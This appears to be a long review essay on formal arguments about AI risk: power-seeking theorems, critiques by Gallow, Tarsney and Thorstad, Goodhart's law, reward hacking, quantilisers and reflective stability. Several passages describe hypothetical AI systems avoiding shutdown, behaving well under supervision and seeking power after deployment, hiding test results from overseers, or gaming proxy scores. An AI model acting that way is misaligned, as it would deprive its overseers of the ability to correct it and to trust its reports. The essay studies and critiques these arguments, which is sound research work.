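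The definition also covers some agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose a committee of two sub-agents rules out any outcome if both prefer the same alternative to it, then picks at random from the rest. If both sub-agents assign death a utility of 10 and every other outcome less, the committee chooses death. If we swap the utilities of death and the cherry for both sub-agents, it chooses the cherry. The pairing works as before, although the committee has no single utility function.

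### Why a tendency is not yet a danger

A chooser that ignores its goal and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times in three. A chooser that always picks death never survives. Changing its goal doesn't change its choice, so it isn't retargetable and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

On average across the six rows of the table, the maximiser, the minimiser and the satisficer also survive exactly two times in three. They distinguish outcomes only by utility, and each outcome gets each utility equally often, so each outcome comes up a third of the time. The survival rate is two thirds because two of the three outcomes count as survival, and it would be the same however hard the agent optimised.

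So the tendency alone does not make a system dangerous. The example assumes that each chooser gets whatever it picks. Even the random chooser in Turner and Tadepalli's longer example first selects a final situation and then carries out a plan that brings it about. They compare this with driving to a randomly chosen destination, as opposed to turning the steering wheel at random. Finding a plan that leads to a particular outcome takes strong optimisation when almost all plans lead elsewhere. The theorem assumes that ability and does not show which systems have it.

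The table also doesn't show what an agent would give up to survive. Suppose Pac-Man can reach the cherry only by harming a bystander. A maximiser that values the cherry at 10 and death at 5 will harm the bystander if it counts the harm as less than 5. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 finds death acceptable and has no reason to harm anyone. With a threshold of 7, it would not accept death and might also harm the bystander.

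Counting utility functions can also give the opposite result. If four of the five opening moves in a game kill the player, and an agent's utilities attach to moves instead of outcomes, most ways of assigning those utilities make it choose a fatal move. Shah's twitching robot, whose utility function covers whole histories, cares about its movements in much the same way. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as both less worrying and less useful than retargetability over outcomes.

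### From possible goals to trained systems

Turner and Tadepalli connect their theorem to machine learning by treating the whole training process as the chooser and the reward function as its parameter. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, couldn't train a player to leave the first room, so no change to the rewards could send the player anywhere else. An algorithm able to explore three more rooms would train a player to stay in the first room for a key if keys earned more than swords, and to leave for a sword if someone swapped the two rewards.

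Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, since people want algorithms that can learn whatever task the reward describes. In 2022 they thought it was safe to train agents on tasks only because the agents could not yet learn the complicated sequences of actions needed to stay switched on against their designers' wishes. They expected that, as agents improved, most reward functions would produce agents that seek power. They call part of this speculation, in particular the assumption that different rewards would give a capable agent different internal goals. They add that their results do not prove anyone will build such agents, and that such agents are no cause for concern if their goals match human interests.

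*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, instead of all goals. It assumes that the agent learns one of these goals. Under some further simplifying assumptions, it proves that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid doing so.

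A cleaning robot might learn in training to value clean floors without encountering an off switch or an unlocked door. A great many goals would fit that training equally well but differ in how they rank shutdown and the situations beyond the door. If many situations are possible beyond the door and only one after shutdown, going through the door is better than shutting down under most of those goals.

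This is closer to real systems than a count of all conceivable goals, but "likely" still depends on how one weights the goals in the set, and a training method might heavily favour some of them. Developers can also include off switches in training, which removes goals that would lead the robot to resist them, at least in situations like those it practised. Clark points out that the result is a proof, not an experiment, and that it replaces the assumption of an optimal agent with an assumption about what training leaves open.

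*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes how training might fail to remove such goals. A system with a broad, misaligned goal could behave well for as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. It would earn high rewards, and training would strengthen the goal that made it behave well. Once it noticed that training was over, it could seek power more openly. This account doesn't mention the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but it assumes the system can predict its supervisors and tell training from deployment.

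### Gallow: useful to have, not always worth pursuing

*Instrumental Divergence*, by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, disputes Bostrom's inference that agents are likely to pursue certain means because those means would help them achieve a wide range of goals. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. Similarly, he argues, an AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources on the way.

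Gallow then assumes that we know nothing about what a superintelligent agent called Sia wants. He gives every way the world could turn out a random utility, independent of the others, and asks which acts her desires are likely to favour. In a single choice between two acts, each is as likely to come out ahead as the other. He finds three biases in more complicated choices:

- Sia tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with one certain result is worth exactly what that result is worth, while an act with four equally likely results is worth their average. Averages are less extreme, so the best option on a long menu is more often one with a certain result.
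- She tends to keep her present desires.
- She tends to choose acts that give her more choices later, since more of her possible plans begin with those acts.

Gallow finds no bias towards survival, better thinking, new technology or resources. The biases towards leaving less to chance and keeping options open can conflict, because an act that keeps options open often leaves more to chance. In a discussion of his draft *Instrumental Convergence?*, he wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in a particular decision.

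He also described his assumptions about rationality there as standard expected utility theory. So his objection applies to idealised maximisers, whose behaviour should be the easiest to predict, and does not assume that real systems fall short of them.

Other philosophers go further. Nate Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that existing accounts of what it means for an act to promote a goal do not support a dangerous form of convergence. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which challenges one of the biases that Gallow accepts.

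The weakest part of Gallow's case is that he draws the utility of each world independently, so an agent could love a world with a million paperclips and hate one with a million and one. Under real goals, similar worlds tend to have similar utilities. Agents that want more paperclips, more profit or fewer cases of malaria can all usually make use of steel, money or time.

Clark considers each goal separately instead of drawing goals at random. If a goal takes time to achieve and the agent has to be running to achieve it, shutdown before then makes success less likely, however common such goals are. Clark's full argument compares how much the agent loses under human oversight with how much it would lose by evading it, which requires complete preferences and the independence axiom. It doesn't cover an agent designed to leave some of the relevant options unranked, or one that thinks its overseers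 might be right to correct it. But if success is all or nothing, the first step requires only that the agent prefer a higher chance of success to a lower one. Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict behaviour.

### Tarsney: some truth, limited predictions

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to state what is right about the claim. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption", and he doubts the argument that agents would have to do so to avoid sure losses. He takes a randomly generated utility function to be one that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no assignment of utilities and is not indifferent between all outcomes. Unlike Gallow, he does not require independence between outcomes.

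Tarsney treats power as the ability to bring about a wide range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one position offers all of another's options and more, a maximiser with a random utility function is more likely to choose it. If the first position extends the agent's options in every direction, as extra money roughly does, the agent is almost certain to choose it. The result is weaker when the positions give access to different outcomes. If relabelling the outcomes would make one set of options part of the other, the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one.

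Gallow warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. An ability that requires no sacrifice is never bad to have, even if it is the ability to dance the Macarena. Tarsney replies that his results also show when an agent would sacrifice something for power. Suppose an agent values its present position at 0.6 and a more powerful one at 0.9, but will end up with 0 if it tries for more power and fails. A maximiser will try if the risk of failure is below one in three.

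He also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can pick one of two powers:

- It can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other three with a chance of 1/3 each.
- It can raise one outcome to a chance of 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each.

An agent that assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth prefers the first power, which gives it an expected utility of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other three prefers the second, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3. Which power is greater therefore depends on how many of the outcomes the agent values.

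The problem mostly disappears if an agent could get nearly absolute power, meaning that it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Almost any maximiser would want that power unless it was already close to satisfied or would have to give up a great deal to get it. But if future AI systems live among many others of similar strength, as humans do, then seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet life. In that case, Tarsney thinks convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what they will do.

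His results depend on maximisation more than Turner and Tadepalli's do. A maximiser will acquire extra options whenever they improve its best available plan by more than it loses in getting them. A satisficer with an acceptable plan has no reason to accept that loss.

Tarsney's argument leaves some gaps. An agent might have an intrinsic dislike of seeking power. He suggests that if we know nothing about the agent, such a dislike is no more likely than an intrinsic liking, but developers who have trained a system to avoid power do know something about it. Also, one agent can gain power without another losing it. For example, if several friends would each accept any pizza that another suggested, each has absolute power over the order. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't give way.

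He does not defend the wider argument for catastrophe. But he points out that people worried about catastrophe don't need to show that power-seeking is nearly certain, because a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be reason enough to worry.

### Thorstad: how much power would an AI seek?

Thorstad thinks the argument for catastrophe needs more than a tendency to seek power. It needs a wide range of intelligent agents to pursue power so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He illustrates the difference with his own case. He values money and hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

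He first considers the argument that flaws in training will produce agents willing to go that far. An agent that values human tea-drinking slightly too much is misaligned, but not dangerously so. The argument works only if training produces agents that give far too little weight to the loss of human power, or that value something else enough to outweigh it. The failures that researchers usually cite are much smaller. In one simulated environment, an agent rewarded when few tomato plants looked dry put a bucket over its head. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

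Thorstad expects more capable systems to make fewer mistakes of this kind, because they understand human morality better. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. He asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave sensible moral reasons.

That is good evidence that the model understood what he meant, but weaker evidence about what an agent would do with tools and a task to finish. Shutdown tests on models examine that more directly. The agents in Carlsmith's argument would also understand that humans object to what they are doing, and the worry is that this won't be enough to stop them.

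Thorstad then raises three objections to the 2019 theorem, and expects many of his points to apply to the later theorems too. The first is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which would help an agent that was already trying to take control but doesn't show that agents will try. Turner and his co-authors only conjectured that link, so this objection succeeds against anyone who cites the theorem as a proof of catastrophe.

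The second is about how the model divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. So either developers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what agents want. The Pac-Man example has the same weakness. If death by each of the four ghosts counts as a separate outcome, there are four ways to die and two to survive, and a maximiser dies under two-thirds of the possible goals.

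There is good reason to expect an agent that wants to deliver parcels to avoid Dreamland, however many kinds of sheep it could count there, because counting sheep doesn't deliver parcels. But that reason depends on what the agent wants, and the number of states it could reach adds no further support.

Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. That does not make him more likely to commit one, because he doesn't have his values by luck. He thinks an intelligent system with imperfect but decent training could likewise reliably learn that shutting down is better than taking power from humanity.

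Krakovna and Kramar offer a partial answer, since they consider only goals compatible with training. A fuller answer would have to show that dangerous goals are compatible with ordinary training and have a substantial chance of arising from it, which counting goals cannot show.

Carlsmith's informal argument does not need to assume that goals are random. Developers choose what to train for, and many of the tasks that customers will pay for are long projects in the outside world. A system trained to complete such projects has a use for money, computing power and freedom from interruption. As Thorstad says, whether it pursues them in ways that harm people depends on how much it cares about those people compared with the project. An agent can care too little about them without being a maximiser. A maximiser would, however, have an extra reason to keep seeking power, since it might take more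 resources to raise a project's chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent. A satisficer with a threshold of 99 per cent would have no reason to do so.

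## What the mathematics of imperfect measures proves

The power-seeking argument needs a system that makes plans, but the flawed-measure argument can start with just some options, a score for each one, and a process that favours high scores. Suppose the program that scores a billion candidate molecules imperfectly predicts how well each one kills a bacterium. A molecule can reach the top of the list because it works well or because the program overrates it. A chemist who always tests the top molecule will usually find that it works less well than its score suggested, even though the program has no preferences and nobody tried to mislead her.

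Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimiser in this broad sense, as any rule that shifts the starting probabilities of different states of the world towards states with high scores. The rule changes nothing when it has no optimising power, and puts almost all the probability on states that score close to the maximum when its power is unlimited. One such rule multiplies each state's probability by e raised to the power k × score, where k is the optimising power, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If two states start out equally likely and score 0 and 1, this rule gives the second a probability of 73 per cent at k = 1 and 99.995 per cent at k = 10.

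An expected-utility maximiser can fit this definition, and so can a training run or a search program. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes the same problem in training a language model, selecting the best of several finished answers, and automatically searching for a better prompt.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Two researchers, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, later distinguished four ways in which a proxy can come apart from its target:

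- Regressional: the proxy and the target are imperfectly correlated. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: the two go together over the usual range but not beyond it. Watering a dry plant helps it, up to the point where the roots drown.
- Causal: raising the proxy does not raise the target. Informative answers tend to be long, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) points out, but padding an answer does not make it more informative.
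- Adversarial: somebody games the proxy on purpose.

Only the adversarial kind needs an agent that understands the measure. The other three can ruin a selection made by a sorting program.

### Light and heavy tails

Suppose an option with true value V gets a proxy score of V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An option that scores t has an expected true value of t/2, because V and X have the same distribution and so each contributes half the score on average.

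The proxy overstates the selected option's true value, but harder selection still helps. The best-scoring of 1,000 options has an expected true value of about 2.3, and the best-scoring of a million about 3.4. Selecting with a perfect measure would give expected values of about 3.2 and 4.9.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of true value. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if options of low value tend to get errors in their favour. Among options that score above a high threshold, the expected true value is then about

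(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × the threshold.

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, the fraction is one half, as before. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is larger than b, which keeps the fraction positive. Without that assumption, it can be negative. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, and options that score above 8 have an expected true value of about −2. A grader swayed by confidence might make errors like these if the worst answers were also the most confident.

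Even in the favourable case, the proxy becomes less useful for telling the best options apart. The correlation between score and true value is 0.71 across all options, but about 0.14 among those that score above 10. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" because the true value still rises with the threshold.

These results depend on how rare extreme errors are. Under a normal distribution, they are so rare that a score of 10 is about 70 billion times more likely to consist of a true value of 5 and an error of 5 than a true value of 0 and an error of 10. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of share returns, has far more extreme values, and a very high total usually comes from one very large part. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that as the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the options above it falls back to the average of all options.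 Their proof assumes that the error is heavy-tailed, that the true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, and that the two are independent.

A proxy with a rare fault behaves similarly. Suppose its score equals the true value, except that one option in 10,000 gets an extra 100 points, whatever it is worth.

| Minimum score | Share of qualifying options with the fault | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
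| 2 | 0.4% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 76% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.01 |

Raising the minimum from 2 to 3 improves the selection. At 5, genuinely good options are so much rarer than faults that the selection works about as well as choosing at random.

Kwa and colleagues note that their model, which keeps every option that scores above a threshold, could describe a satisficer that picks randomly among acceptable actions. A satisficer with a high threshold therefore has the same problem as a maximiser.

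A return to the average is disappointing, but it is catastrophic only if the average option is terrible. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when extra optimisation is useless and strong when it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a strong case in which true value averages 1 and cannot fall below 0, and the largest errors occur mostly in options with almost no true value. In one version, the expected true value of options that score above 10 is about 0.14. For those that score above 100, it is about 0.0001.

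To find out which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are AI models trained to predict how highly people would rate an answer. They scored 30,000 sequences of random text and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. But in experiments with other reward models, quality fell when optimisation went far enough, which light-tailed, independent errors cannot explain.

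Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent of true value. They give an example in which the proxy is exact for very good and very bad options but has widely scattered errors for those with a true value between −1 and 1. The proxy is unbiased because its errors average zero at every level of true value. But nearly all the highest scores go to mediocre options with large positive errors, so the expected true value never rises much. A developer who checked only that the proxy was right on average would miss this problem.

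### What the measure leaves out

A proxy can also be perfectly accurate about part of what people want and ignore the rest. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources, where people care about several attributes and the proxy covers only some of them. In its example, the designers of a content recommendation system can easily measure advertising revenue and, with some effort, the quality of engagement, but can hardly measure the community's well-being. The system improves things overall at first. Later it can increase revenue and engagement only by reducing diversity and well-being, and people end up worse off overall than when it started.

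Suppose a budget of 100 is split between a and b, and the proxy measures only a. The harm depends on how much people mind having very little b. The table compares two possibilities.

| a | b | True value if it is ln a + ln b | True value if it is √a + √b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.8 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.6 | 10.9 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 | 10.1 |
| 100 | 0 | falls without limit | 10.0 |

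Both columns have the same proxy, budget and optimiser. With logarithms, no amount of a makes up for the absence of b, whereas with square roots, people who lose b entirely are worse off by less than a third.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising any proxy that leaves something out will eventually push true value below any given level, if two conditions hold. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must produce a world that is either impossible or worse than that level. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If b could not drop below 10, the loss in the logarithmic case would stop at 6.8.

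In the proof, the optimiser is a black box that drives the proxy to its highest possible value. The result holds whatever method the optimiser uses, and it requires neither coherence axioms nor the assumption that the system wants to survive.

### Measures that are almost right

Cross and colleagues report that Neth, reviewing this result in 2026, found it insightful but limited, because a proxy might cover everything people care about and still be simpler than their real values. Cross and colleagues examine proxies that include every attribute but weigh them differently than people do. In their example, an agent running a restaurant cares, as its owners do, about the number of meals served and how satisfied the customers are. If it puts too much weight on the number of meals, it may buy the cheapest ingredients and give up on satisfaction altogether. Such a proxy still rules out pure waste,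 because the agent will never accept less of one attribute without gaining some of the other.

They also ask how accurate a proxy can be and still lead to the worst outcome. Two trains approach a junction where an agent controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, with 0 for a crash. The agent's values are the same except that it gives the crash 1, so it chooses the crash despite being right about the other three settings. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a proxy that is wrong about only one of them could lead to the same result. A developer who tested 1,000 settings at random would have about one chance in a thousand of finding the error.

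The proof works only if people regard no setting as perfect. If values are capped at 1 and people give some settings a 1, a proxy can rank the crash above every other setting only by misjudging all of those settings as well as the crash, because no score can exceed 1. So the result is less threatening if people would be entirely happy with many different outcomes.

Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world that varies continuously, a catastrophic proxy exists for any test that allows some error, however strict the test is. Their proxy matches the true values except for a very thin spike at the worst state. They acknowledge that this proxy is unnatural and that the proof shows only that such proxies exist. Estimating how likely they are would require knowing which proxies training tends to produce. The theorems about power-seeking also lack this kind of information about training.

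### Does the argument need a goal after all?

Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that Goodhart's law is about goal-directed behaviour, and his stubbed-toe example, in which the error is harmless, was meant to support this. But the toe example differs from the train crash in how bad the overrated option is, which doesn't depend on whether a goal-directed agent chose it. The trains would still crash if an engineer used a sorting program to pick the highest-scoring switch setting.

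Goals matter more for the size of the danger. A program that ranks molecules can at worst recommend a bad molecule, and the chemist can stop using it. A system that searches through long plans has many more options, including hiding test results from her or preventing her from changing the score. Such plans may score well because they protect the score. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and it brings in the power-seeking argument. Without power-seeking, the damage from a flawed measure is limited by what the system already controls, though it may still be great if the system directs a power grid or a country's investment.

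### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed quantilisers as a way to get some of the benefit of optimisation while limiting the harm. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of her article, gives the example of an expected-utility maximiser that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would start from the trades that a trusted source, such as a group of human traders, might make, rank them by expected profit and pick at random from the top 1 per cent.

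Let p(x) be the chance that the source picks option x, and c(x) the harm x would do, which is never negative. The quantiliser picks each option in the top fraction q with probability p(x)/q and never picks any other. So its expected harm is

the sum of p(x)c(x)/q over the top fraction ≤ 1/q × the sum of p(x)c(x) over all options.

Summing each option's probability times its harm gives the expected harm of the trusted source. If that is 0.001, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has an expected harm of at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. It reaches that limit only if all the harmful trades are among the most profitable 1 per cent.

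The proof makes no assumption about the tails of the error or about which attributes the measure leaves out, so it avoids the difficulties of the earlier results. It does assume that the source is safe. *when to use quantilization*, a forum post, suggests why that might be reasonable: people who teach a system may forget to mention some possible failures, but they should remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The post also argues that a quantiliser gives the best guaranteed minimum of true value if the measure's only flaw is that it omits some costs. A satisficer has no comparable guarantee, since one acceptable option might be to build a maximiser.

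Choosing the best of n samples from the source, a common way to get better answers from a language model, has a similar limit. An option can be chosen only if it is sampled, which has a probability of at most n × p(x). The expected harm is therefore at most n times that of the source, so for the best of 100 trades it is also at most 0.1. Mild selection from a safe source is fairly safe whatever the measure, but the limit becomes too loose to be useful as n grows.

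It also becomes worthless if a system makes many such choices in a row. If each choice carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster, 20 independent choices carry an 88 per cent chance. The problem is worse when the harm takes several steps. Suppose a crash requires three particular trades in succession, and human traders make each of them one time in 1,000, so that they would cause the crash once in a billion attempts. A quantiliser applied to each trade separately could make each one up to 100 times more likely. That would raise the chance of a crash by a factor of up to a million, to as much as one in 1,000.

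A designer can avoid this by ranking whole three-trade plans and choosing once from the top 1 per cent. The factor is then 100 again, but the selection is much weaker because it is spread over three trades. No choice of q lets the system find a plan the source would never produce. A quantiliser based on human chemists would probably not discover a cure that no human chemist could think of.

### When limits on optimisation are enough

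Developers who train language models on human ratings usually limit optimisation in another way, by adding a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's behaviour has moved from that of the original. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the factor by which each output has become more or less likely, weighted by how often the new model produces that output.

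A quantiliser limits how much likelier each option can become, while a KL penalty limits only an average. For example, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of about 4.6 from its source and would pick a one-in-a-billion option at most once in ten million times. Another system could stay below 4.6 and still pick that option a fifth of the time. Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are heavy-tailed, some models get an arbitrarily high score while staying very close to the original and doing no better by the true standard. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, developers can raise true value as far as they like by relaxing the penalty. Kwa and colleagues add that the bad models are only some of those with high scores, and training may not find them.

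*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes a related point about searches for better prompts. Even if a developer limits how many words the search can change, changing a few can greatly alter the model's behaviour. Stopping when the score levels off is also unreliable, because true quality may start to fall while the score is still rising. The developer needs evidence of quality from something the search has not been optimising.

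Two other papers from 2026 modify the choice of the best of n samples. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) softens the choice, so that the top-scoring answer is not always chosen. If the errors are normally distributed, the amount by which the score overrates the chosen answer stays below a fixed limit however many samples there are, whereas under the ordinary method it grows without limit. The drawback is that the chosen answer no longer outscores a typical one nearly every time, even on the proxy. With one setting, it does so at most 76 per cent of the time. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and proves that this improves on the ordinary method in a simplified setting that is not meant to be realistic.

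*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that developers need to work on both the reward signal and the strength of optimisation, because weaker optimisation does not fix an unreliable signal and a reshaped signal will still fail under very aggressive optimisation.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when an agent becomes more capable but its objective stays fixed. The objective scores outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. The agent knows its environment and picks whatever gives the highest expected proxy reward, so it is an expected-utility maximiser whose utility function is the proxy. They consider worlds where most possible outcomes are worth far less than the present one. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will fall over, but a superintelligent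 robot that maximises an equally random reward function might rearrange the world into something with no value for humans. A designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information to specify a safe objective for such an agent.

They also prove that limiting capability to the right level avoids catastrophe and yields valuable outcomes. This supports limits in principle, but a developer would still have to find that level, using measures that might have the same errors.

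Cross and colleagues see quantilisers as one possible way forward. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that satisficers and quantilisers restrict planning everywhere, including where strong optimisation would be harmless, and are unlikely to be worth the loss of performance. This objection does not dispute the guarantee, but a developer whose rivals use maximisers may be unwilling to accept that loss.

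Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest changing the objective as the system works. People would tell the system to improve the attributes that matter most at the moment, watch the results, and update the list before the neglected attributes fell too far. In their model, each round makes things better if the system doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world faster than people can respond. People must also remain able to change the objective, which a power-seeking system might try to prevent.

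## Which limiting cases are worth studying

The optimiser in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof drives its proxy to the highest possible value, and the 2019 theorem on power-seeking assumes an agent that always acts optimally. No real machine will do either. Physicists learn from frictionless slopes, which don't exist either, because a real slope behaves more like one as it gets smoother. An ideal optimiser is informative in the same way if real systems behave more like it as they improve. Grace thinks this is true of expected utility, and that a system moving towards maximising it will behave differently even if it never gets there.

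But a system can behave differently on the way to a limit than it does at the limit. For example, if a proxy has a rare fault, stricter selection helps at first and becomes useless only later. Studying only the limit would miss the early benefit. So we need to know how far a real system is from the limit, as well as what happens there.

One sign that a system is close to the ideal is that its behaviour is easier to predict from its goal than from its inner workings. The forum post *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* argues that any definition of goal-directedness should capture this. It gives Shah's example that he could not predict the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, but could predict that Carlsen would beat him. The review also describes a program by Laurent Orseau and two colleagues that estimates whether a goal or a simple mechanism better explains a path through a small simulated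 world. The program classified running in circles as mechanical and going straight to a particular zone as goal-directed.

### The case for studying maximisers

*Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some respect if, given the chance to rewrite its code or design a successor, it would only produce something that thinks the same way in that respect. Its example is an agent that cares only about paperclips, which would only try to build other agents that care only about paperclips, since any other kind would normally make fewer paperclips.

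Stability matters because a proof about a system may not apply after the system modifies itself. *Why Reflective Stability is Important* gives the example of a designer who proves that a search through possible programs cannot find a malicious one, assuming the search stops after 100 rounds. If more rounds give better results, an AI that can edit its own code has a reason to raise the limit, and the proof then no longer applies. The designer could forbid such edits, but the ban would be another part of the system that might break under optimisation.

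*Closest stable alternative preferences* calls the stability of expected-utility maximisers "almost a theorem". A maximiser judges a possible successor by its own utility function, and a successor that maximises the same function will usually do best by that standard. The post lists several exceptions, including cases where other agents care about the maximiser's internal workings. Suppose a paperclip maximiser's programmers can read its code and will switch it off unless it gives real weight to human welfare. A promise won't satisfy them, because an unchanged maximiser would later break it. The maximiser would then make the most paperclips by changing itself to care about human welfare as well.

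*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches formal conditions under which agents that reason with probabilities and maximise expected utility keep their properties over time. Earlier researchers had studied agents that must prove that their actions meet some standard. Such an agent has trouble approving a successor that reasons as it does, because Löb's theorem prevents a consistent logical system from proving in general that whatever it proves is true. Stuart Armstrong noticed that agents that reason with probabilities avoid this obstacle.

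In a forum debate about DragonGod's views, one commenter defended maximisers on these grounds, arguing that they seemed no more obviously unstable than any alternative, without claiming that they are stable. Aligning a system that can rewrite itself requires some of its properties to survive the rewriting, so a nearly stable agent is a sensible place to start.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher who reviewed Shah's post, thinks strongly goal-directed agents are worth studying because they are a simple case for developing theory. She accepts that the coherence theorems do not imply that an agent has goals. But to her, trying to understand weakly goal-directed agents before strongly goal-directed ones seems like trying to understand molecules without understanding atoms. However, she does not think the assumptions behind the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem are good enough for studying goal-directed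 behaviour, and the learning model she favours hardly looks like expected-utility maximisation.

Shah offered Google Maps as a system that plans well without seeking power. Kosoy replied that it only searches a map that people gave it, whereas an agent that builds its own sophisticated model of the world will discover that resources and survival are useful. She also thought it would make little difference if the AI only proposed plans and a human carried them out, since someone who blindly follows a plan they can't understand becomes an extension of the AI. That reply is convincing for plans nobody can check, but weaker for a system like Google Maps, whose users can see where the route goes.

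Another commenter in the debate about DragonGod's views thought that people overuse the maximiser mainly because they lack a good formal theory of weaker outcome-seekers. The economist Robert Aumann worked out a version of expected utility without the completeness axiom, but the utility function is then no longer unique. The commenter's complaint is too pessimistic for some questions, since Turner and Tadepalli's theorem covers satisficers and the limit on a quantiliser's expected harm doesn't involve a maximiser. Neither result covers what such a system would do if it could rewrite itself.

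### Stable agents without utility functions

Scott Garrabrant says reflective stability led him to reject utility functions. He objects to the independence axiom. The usual argument for it assumes that an agent who sees how a coin landed stops caring about what would have happened if it had landed the other way. An updateless agent keeps caring. It chooses a policy for all possible observations in advance, then follows that policy whatever it observes.

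Agents that do update have a reason to change themselves. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails, it asks the agent for €100. On heads, it pays the agent €10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. An agent that updates will refuse to pay once it sees tails, because paying can no longer gain it anything. Before the toss, however, the expected gain is 0.5 × €10,000 − 0.5 × €100 = €4,950 for an agent that pays and zero for one that refuses. The agent would therefore rewrite itself in advance so that it pays.

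Garrabrant is willing to treat a couple as an agent with preferences of its own. Suppose one partner wants to live in Lisbon and the other in Oslo. As a couple they count the cities as equally good, but they would rather toss a coin than pick either, because the toss gives both partners a fair chance. This violates the independence axiom, which implies that if the cities are equally good, mixing each with an even chance of Lisbon should produce two equally good options. The couple prefers the second mixture, a coin toss between the cities, to the first, which is just Lisbon.

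Suppose the coin lands on Oslo. If the couple updates, they compare a certain trip to Oslo with another toss, prefer the toss, and might pay a euro for it every time. An updateless couple decided beforehand to go where the coin sent them, so they go to Oslo and lose nothing. No utility function over the two cities fits their choices. One would fit if "Oslo after a fair toss" counted as a different outcome from "Oslo", but that kind of redescription makes every policy a maximiser.

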